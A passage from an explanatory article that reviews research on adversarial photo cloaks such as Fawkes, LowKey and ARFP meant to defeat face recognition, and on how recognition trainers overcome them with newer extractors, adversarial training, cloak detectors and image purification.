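The program can also search for a cloak that works on several extractors at once. In the four-pixel example, suppose a second surrogate has the effects +3, +2, −1 and −2. Adding these to the first surrogate's effects gives +5, +1, +2 and −4, so the program brightens the first three pixels and darkens the last. The shift in the first surrogate drops from 64 to 48, but the shift in the trainer's extractor doubles from 16 to 32.

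LowKey shows the same trade-off on real photos. Cherepanova and colleagues made cloaks using their four 152-layer extractors together, then tested the cloaks on the four 50-layer ones. The right person appeared among the first 50 results for 3.2 percent of queries on average. When they made the cloaks with one 152-layer extractor at a time, the average was 15.4 percent.

Chow and colleagues wanted to know which extractors to combine. They first collect the photos that each extractor misidentifies without any cloak. If two extractors fail on the same photos, they are probably alike and add little to each other. The diversity of a team $T$ with $S$ members is

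$$d(T)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{F\in T}\big[1-\lambda(T;F)\big]$$

where $\lambda(T;F)$ measures how far the other members agree with $F$ on the photos that $F$ gets wrong. Computing it requires no cloaks, so comparing many teams is quick. Out of 28 possible pairs, the one with the highest diversity also gave the best protection, over 20 percent better than a random pair.

The best pair was an EfficientNet trained on MS-Celeb-1M and a ResNet50 trained on Glint360K. P3-Masks made with this pair had a protection rate of 90.7 percent against the ResNet50 trained on VGGFace2, compared with 55.3 percent for masks made with the two similar ResNets. Against the ResNet50 trained on WebFace600K, the rates were 96.6 and 73.2 percent.

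Adding more surrogates of the same kind can weaken protection. When Chow and colleagues added a third ResNet trained on MS-Celeb-1M to the two similar ones, protection against the EfficientNet fell from 11.4 to 2.4 percent, presumably because the search fitted the cloak even more closely to what these ResNets have in common.

The diverse pair's high numbers come from a test on six unfamiliar extractors that were still related to the surrogates. Each shared either its design family or its training photos with one of them, and all six had the same loss. However, Chow and colleagues found that cloaks from a diverse team of three also worked on FaceNet and MagFace, which have other losses.

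Wang and colleagues tested Protego's cloaks against ten public extractors, treating each in turn as the trainer's and computing the cloaks on the other nine. When both query and gallery photos were cloaked, recall fell to between a fifth and a half of its level without cloaks. But the nine can include extractors very similar to the trainer's. In the main test, three had the same design and training data as the trainer's extractor and differed only in the loss function.

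In a second, more demanding experiment, Wang and colleagues picked three diverse surrogates and tested the cloaks on MagFace and FaceNet, neither of which was among the ten. Recall dropped from 98 to 34 percent on MagFace and from 82 to 20 percent on FaceNet, a large effect for only three surrogates. Like the other results in this part, these are for matching by extractors that had already been trained.

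### Why LPID's results answer a different question

Oh and colleagues computed LPID noise with a small ResNet-18 and tested it on four network designs. As in their main test, they trained each network from scratch to tell apart 25 people, all of them protected.

| Noise | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 75.2 |
| Error-minimising | 38.0 | 33.2 | 43.1 | 37.5 |
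| LPID | 6.3 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 6.9 |

*Trainer's accuracy on clean photos in percent, from Oh and colleagues. Guessing would give 4 percent.*

Accuracy stays between 4.4 and 9.1 percent, so the change of design that weakens P3-Masks so much hardly matters for LPID noise. This is because these networks learned from the noisy photos and acquired the weakness during training, whereas a P3-Mask has to exploit reactions that the trainer's extractor already has. LPID noise only has to be easier to learn than a face, and a simple pattern that always comes with the same name is probably easy for almost any design to learn.

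For the same reason, we can't use the table to predict what happens with a pretrained extractor. Oh and colleagues assume that the trainer has no pretrained model. If the trainer instead downloads a face extractor, the classifier is trained only on feature vectors. If the noise barely changes those vectors, the classifier can't learn the pattern and has to rely on the face. If the noise does change them, some protection might remain, though the pattern would then compete with features that already separate people well.

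A trainer could also continue training the whole extractor on the noisy photos. The closest evidence comes from work by Li and colleagues on pictures of objects, in which pretraining removed much or nearly all of the effect of the older noise.

Testing LPID on a finished extractor would take little computation. A researcher could run the noisy photos of the 25 people through the ten public extractors that Wang and colleagues used, fit a small classifier to the feature vectors, and count how many clean photos it identifies correctly.

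## Does a cloak last when newer extractors arrive or the trainer adapts?

Cloaks often don't last. They can fail on newer extractors, and a trainer who can run the cloaking program can train a model to recognize faces despite its cloaks. In a paper first posted in 2021, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued that cloaking posted photos can't protect people from large recognition systems, however good the cloaks become.

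### Why the trainer has the last move

When a crawler downloads Alice's photo, the copy keeps the cloak it had then, and nothing she does afterwards changes it. A trainer can later run a new extractor on that copy, unless they deleted the photos and kept only feature vectors. Clearview, at least, stores the images.

Alice's face also changes slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research showing that a system built from photos of a 20-year-old can still reliably recognise the same person at 30, so a scraped photo stays useful for years. (Photos of children probably go out of date faster.)

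Finally, Alice has to pick a cloak before anyone scrapes the photo. The trainer picks an extractor later, in secret, and she never finds out whether the cloak worked. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point in their survey of protective image changes and add that researchers still test most of these protections against opponents who adapt little or not at all.

If all this is right, Alice's cloak has to defeat every method the trainer might obtain for as long as her face stays recognisable, because the trainer needs only one that works. The argument doesn't prove that such a method will arrive. That depends on whether extractors keep changing in ways that defeat old cloaks, which experiments would have to test.

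### Why a new cloak doesn't rescue old photos

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe cloaking as a game played in rounds. In each round, the user posts new photos, and the trainer may use everything collected so far. Either side may change its method between rounds. Earlier studies treated cloaking as a single exchange in which the user cloaks some photos, the trainer builds a system, and the researchers count the errors.

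| Round | Cloak on Alice's new photos | Cloaks the trainer can resist | Photos the trainer uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | round 1 | Alice is safe |
| 2 | A | A | rounds 1 and 2 | the system recognises her |
| 3 | B | A | rounds 1 and 2 | the system recognises her |

In round 3 Alice switches to a better cloak, which the trainer can't resist. The trainer simply ignores her new photos and uses the old ones. To stay safe, she needs

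$$\mathrm{train}_i(\text{photos from round } j)\ \text{to fail on her for every } j\le i$$

where $\mathrm{train}_i$ is the trainer's method in round $i$. After five rounds, this covers 15 combinations of method and photos.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested what happens when a Fawkes user switches to a newer cloak. Version 1.0 protected users completely against the Celeb1M extractor, which it also used as its surrogate. But when half of a user's photos carried cloaks from the original release and half carried the new ones, the system misidentified the user only 6 percent of the time. The old cloaks didn't work against Celeb1M, so a nearest-photo search could match the user to those photos as if they were uncloaked.

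After Microsoft's Azure service began to recognise cloaked users, Fawkes's developers made a patch, but it had the same limit because it could only help with photos that people had yet to post. The developers couldn't see what Microsoft had changed. "We don't know what happened", one of them, Emily Wenger, said, according to NDTV.

### Seven extractors in order of date

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues checked whether cloaks fail in practice by running their nearest-photo test on seven extractors, with each of 20 FaceScrub celebrities in turn as the user. They cloaked the 70 percent of each user's photos that the trainer would scrape and kept the other 30 percent as clean queries. The extractors were already trained, so the test measured protection against matching.

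| Trainer's extractor, oldest first | Fawkes, July 2020 | LowKey, January 2021 | Fawkes 1.0, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | fails | works | works |
| WebFace | works | works | works |
| VGG-Face | fails | works | works |
| Celeb1M | fails | works | works |
| ArcFace | fails | works | works |
| MagFace | fails | works | fails |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | fails | fails | fails |

*Results from Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. "Works" means that the cloaks raised the error rate substantially.*

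CLIP is an OpenAI network trained on pictures and their captions. The researchers trained it further on two face collections, then blended the new weights with the original ones. The resulting model recognised 92 percent of clean photos, so its error rate for an unprotected person was about 8 percent. LowKey raised that rate to 16 percent, but the model still named the user correctly about five times in six.

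MagFace came out eight months after the first release of Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues take these failures as evidence that cloaks become less effective over time, but the table is weaker support for this than it appears. The first Fawkes release also failed against extractors that predated it, so its failure against MagFace is weak evidence of such a decline. The update, Fawkes 1.0, failed against MagFace even though MagFace came out a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace, which came out two months after LowKey.

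These results show that a cloak can fail on an extractor its designers didn't plan for, even one closely related to the surrogate they used. MagFace and the Fawkes 1.0 surrogate are both ResNets trained on MS-Celeb-1M, with different losses. New extractors make the problem worse by giving the trainer more to choose from.

A second experiment isolates the effect of time better, although it used pictures of objects. The researchers used four ImageNet networks from 2015 to compute adversarial changes, then tested the altered pictures on later networks. A network from December 2015 labelled 8 percent of them correctly. The best network from 2018 managed 49 percent, and one from October 2020 reached 57 percent, compared with 83 percent on clean pictures. The rise wasn't steady, since one network from 2019 scored only 26 percent. But a trainer can choose whichever new network best resists old cloaks.

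### A trainer who has the cloaking program

A trainer who can run the program that made the cloaks doesn't need to wait for a newer extractor. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so anyone can cloak a collection of known faces and get matching pairs of clean and cloaked photos. An extractor trained on both versions under the same name gradually learns to give them similar feature vectors. The trainer hopes it will then also resist cloaks on people it has never seen.

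Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained an extractor further on clean and cloaked photos of 265 FaceScrub people, then tested it on other people. Against an ordinary WebFace extractor, the three cloaking tools had protected users 55 to 77 percent of the time. The adapted extractor misidentified users of these tools no more often than it misidentified the average person. The extra training took only 500 steps of 32 photos each. The researchers started from an extractor that Fawkes's developers had made robust and released with their program.

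The adapted extractor also resisted the cloaks on a second collection, PubFig. The same approach worked both when the trainer fitted a classifier to a finished extractor and when they trained the two together. Training them together let the cloaked photos change the extractor's weights, so that result is also evidence against cloaks protecting people whose photos are used to train the extractor.

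Fawkes's developers had tried a trainer with a highly robust extractor in 2020. They gave the user's surrogate 3 passes of adversarial training and the trainer's extractor 20. Protection against a fitted classifier fell to 64 percent. It returned to 100 percent when they raised the budget from 0.007 to above 0.01, which made the changes more visible. Alice could use the larger budget only if she chose it before posting. The developers acknowledged that later research might produce robust extractors that lose less accuracy, so they didn't consider their cloaks future-proof.

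Adversarial training normally prepares a network for image changes that an attacker will design against that network. A trainer facing old cloaks has an easier task because those cloaks can no longer change.

Trainers might still avoid a robust extractor because it is less accurate, especially if few people use cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore combined a robust extractor with a more accurate one. Their system runs the more accurate extractor first and uses the robust one only if the first finds no close match. They set the threshold for a close match so that fewer than 2 percent of clean photos went through both. With MagFace as the first extractor, the pair was at least as accurate as MagFace alone on clean photos and still recognised most cloak users.

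Alice could try to beat this system by working with Bob. She would give her photos his features so that the first extractor confidently labels Bob "Alice". The trainer could respond by checking whether the matching gallery photo is cloaked.

### Spotting a cloak

A detector for cloaked photos is easy to build. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small network on clean and cloaked photos of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. It classified 99.8 percent of photos correctly for LowKey and for the strongest setting of Fawkes, and 99.1 percent for the weakest. A detector trained only on Fawkes was 99.4 percent accurate on LowKey, but one trained only on LowKey found just 44 percent of the Fawkes photos.

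A trainer can use the detector to throw out Alice's cloaked photos and keep any clean ones. Wrongly flagging a clean photo does little harm here, because the trainer only loses one usable picture. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also worry that police might single out people who use cloaks. The detector would be much less reliable for that purpose. Half of the photos in the test were cloaked. If only one in 10,000 were, an error rate of 0.2 percent on clean photos would produce about 20 false alarms for every cloaked photo the detector caught.

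### Would a secret for each user help?

The trainer's shortcut depends on other people's cloaks resembling Alice's. In a footnote, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool could add secret randomness for each user, so that learning to resist one person's cloaks would not help against another's. They call designing such a tool an open problem. Such a tool also wouldn't stop a trainer who waits for a better extractor, because that trainer never needs to study the cloaks.

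Fawkes 1.0 already included a random choice of models, according to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), but the adapted extractor still recognised Fawkes users. Anyone with the program can run it many times and collect the variants.

Alice's personal cloak differs from Bob's mostly because their photos differ. The method for turning photos into a cloak is public, so a trainer could compute personal cloaks for thousands of celebrities and teach an extractor to resist them. Whether that resistance would carry over to Alice's cloak is an open question, but the Fawkes and LowKey results make it seem likely. Those tools compute a new cloak for every photo, and the extractor still learned to resist them.

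Reusing a pattern also makes it easier to recover. If a friend posts the clean version of a picture that Alice posted with a cloak, a trainer can subtract one from the other to get the pattern, apart from compression errors. Without a clean copy, averaging many of Alice's cloaked photos might still work. Suppose the brightness of a pixel varies by about 40 steps from one photo to the next. Over 100 photos, the variation in the average shrinks to about 4 steps, while a fixed pattern of up to 8 steps stays the same. The trainer would still have to separate the pattern from Alice's average face, which is mostly smooth. Recovering Protego's pattern this way would take more work because it moves with the pose.

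*Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ARFP, a method in which a generator makes each cloak from the photo, a random number and a 256-bit key that only the user knows. A different key produces a different cloak for the same photo. During training, a second network tries to restore the original photo from the cloaked one, and the generator learns to make this difficult. The user can recover the photo with the key, but a key with one wrong bit produces a badly damaged picture.

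ARFP was compared with Fawkes and Chameleon, the system that makes P3-Masks, after three kinds of cloak removal. DiffPure adds noise to a photo and then uses an image generator to clean it up. CycleGAN learns from separate sets of cloaked and clean photos, while BINN learns from cloaked and clean versions of the same photos.

| Cloak | After DiffPure | After CycleGAN | After BINN |
|---|---|---|---|
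| Fawkes | 23.1 | 18.4 | 10.1 |
| Chameleon, personal | 70.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| ARFP, with secret key | 93.4 | 86.5 | 91.2 |

*Protection rate in percent, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues. The extractors were already trained, so the test measured protection against matching.*

Chameleon's personal cloaks survived BINN better than Fawkes's, but the system still recognised the person in 78 percent of attempts. So a personal pattern provides little secrecy once a trainer has learned from pairs. ARFP's key does seem to matter, because without it protection after BINN fell from 91.2 to 41.2 percent. Without the practice against a restoring network, protection fell to 24.5 percent, so the key alone doesn't explain the result.

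A trainer with the ARFP program could generate pairs under thousands of keys and train a restorer on all of them. If that restorer also worked on keys not used in training, keeping a key secret would offer little protection. Zhang, Yang and colleagues say their results are not a formal guarantee.

### Cloaks on more recent extractors

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) reports the clearest recent test. The researchers computed per-photo cloaks on extractors from 2016 to 2019 and tried them on three newer ones, trained on the large face collections WebFace600K and Glint360K. They again measured protection against matching, by checking whether an extractor still matched each cloaked photo with the clean original at a threshold that lets 1 percent of strangers' photos match.

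They also changed how they prepared the photo for the extractor. Many studies shrink the whole picture to the extractor's input size, but real systems usually straighten and crop the face first, a step called alignment.

| Cloak | Older extractors, whole photo | Older extractors, aligned face | Newer extractors, whole photo | Newer extractors, aligned face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search with momentum | 54.8 | 24.4 | 40.9 | 1.9 |
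| Same, with alignment in the search | 68.2 | 74.6 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| Search with a learned budget map | 92.9 | 86.0 | 75.5 | 35.1 |
| Same, with alignment in the search | 95.9 | 98.2 | 93.0 | 83.9 |

*Protection rate in percent, from Parlayıcı and colleagues.*

The fall from 40.9 to 1.9 percent comes from alignment, not from newer extractors. Alignment resamples the photo at different points and at a larger scale, so fine changes computed for one pixel grid partly cancel on another. The effect of newer extractors appears in the two columns for aligned faces, where protection is lower against the newer ones in every row, by 14 to 51 points.

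Part of that gap may come from similarity among the older extractors. In the tests on those, Parlayıcı and colleagues computed each cloak on three of the four and tested it on the fourth, which was often closely related to the three surrogates. The newer extractors differed more from the surrogates in design and training data, as well as in age.

The last row shows that a cloak computed on extractors from 2019 or earlier still protected 83.9 percent of photos on the newer ones if the search had included alignment. LowKey's search already included it in 2021, which may help explain why LowKey outlasted Fawkes in the earlier tests. Parlayıcı and colleagues read the evaluation code or papers of 13 protection methods. For the later methods, none of the evaluation code they could read aligned faces itself. One of these methods, Protego, crops the face in its tests without aligning it, so its recall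 figures may be too favourable.

Lab tests that aligned the faces also came closer to the results from commercial services than tests on whole photos did. One set of plain cloaks gave 72 percent protection in the whole-photo test, 13.0 percent in the aligned test, and 13.1 percent against Face++, a commercial service.

Other recent papers add less evidence on this question. In *FairDeFace* (2025), Fawkes protected people several tens of percent less often than earlier reports had suggested. The paper offers as one explanation that some versions of ArcFace came out after Fawkes 1.0, but its experiment didn't separate the extractors' age from other differences. *AuraMask* (2026) compared Fawkes and LowKey with artistic photo filters, but it still used ArcFace, VGGFace2 and FaceNet, so it can't show how well the tools work against current extractors. Even the newer extractors in the table above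 use face collections described in 2021 and 2022.

P3-Masks made with a Glint360K extractor among the surrogates worked against an extractor trained on WebFace600K, so developers can make new personal cloaks that work against newer extractors. This doesn't show that an older personal cloak would still work against them.

### Can a trainer clean the photos instead?

A trainer can keep the same extractor by removing the cloak from the photos, and image generators that do this well are now easy to get. These generators, called diffusion models, make pictures by removing noise step by step, and they can remove a faint cloak along with the noise. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) describes pre-trained diffusion models as effective at stripping adversarial changes from photos, and offers a cloak meant to resist them.

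Some protections survive general-purpose cleaning. *AEGIS* (2025) applies adversarial changes to 3D face avatars and tests them against 49 kinds of processing, including compression, denoising and face restoration. With the less visible version of the changes, a recognition system matched the processed avatars to the right person in 4.8 percent of attempts on average, and in 15 percent after the most aggressive cleaning. But the tools named in that test, such as the face restorer GFPGAN, hadn't been trained on examples of AEGIS. In the ARFP experiment, BINN, which had learned from pairs, did the most damage to Fawkes and Chameleon. A trainer who has the protection program can produce as many pairs as they want.

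### When the cloaked photo is the query

Alice can move after the trainer if she cloaks the photo that someone wants to identify. The trainer already has an extractor and a gallery, so she can adapt her cloak to them. If her old cloak stops working, she can use a better one for the next picture. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that this situation favours the user, and their argument doesn't cover it.

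This advantage holds only if the system processes a photo soon after she cloaks it. Someone may use her profile picture as a query five years later, and by then its cloak is as fixed as the cloak on a gallery photo. She also cannot alter the pictures that street cameras take of her.

Operators often add query photos to their gallery of reference photos after identifying the person shown, according to *SoK*, a review of tools against face recognition by Wenger, Shan and two other developers of Fawkes. US Customs and Border Protection, for example, does this with pictures of foreign travellers.

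Fan and colleagues also ran their test, in which recognised photos join the gallery, with cloaked photos as queries. The gallery started with one clean photo of the person. Recognition rose from 13.8 to 97.1 percent with TIP-IM, and from 28.5 to 98.8 percent with plain pixel noise. A few early photos recognised despite their cloaks were enough to expose the rest. Alice could change her method for later pictures, but in this experiment she had cloaked them all in advance, as someone with an existing profile would have.

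Wenger and colleagues point out that most tools aren't designed to withstand a tracker who is after one particular person, since a tracker that determined has easier ways to identify them.

### What is a delay worth?

According to UChicago CS, Fawkes's developers expected trainers to adapt but thought cloaks would still make recognition harder and more expensive.

Adapting is probably inexpensive for a large company. Once it has an extractor that resists a cloaking tool, it can use that extractor on the photos of everyone who relied on the tool. It has to recompute its gallery, but it would do that anyway when switching to a more accurate extractor. Cloaks are more likely to work against a small operator who downloads an extractor and never updates it.

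How long a cloak needs to last depends on the threat. A cloak that works for a year offers some protection to someone who fears being identified in the weeks after a protest, but it is nearly useless to someone hiding from a violent former partner. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that cloaks can also do harm, because a cautious person who would have posted no photos may post some, trusting the cloak. Nobody seems to have measured how many users do this.

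For many adults, cloaking may not delay recognition at all. A trainer can avoid cloaked photos by using only those posted before the first cloaking tools came out in 2020, then match new pictures against them. This wouldn't work on people who were children or had no photos online at that time.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation against invasive face recognition, and that technology won't protect them. Wenger thinks regulation might help in the long run but expects companies to look for loopholes. She says there will always be a gap between what the law allows and what people want, and that tools like Fawkes fill it (quoted by UChicago CS). No cloak can remove photos that a company has already copied, but a court or regulator can order the company to delete them, which would leave it with nothing to run a better extractor on.
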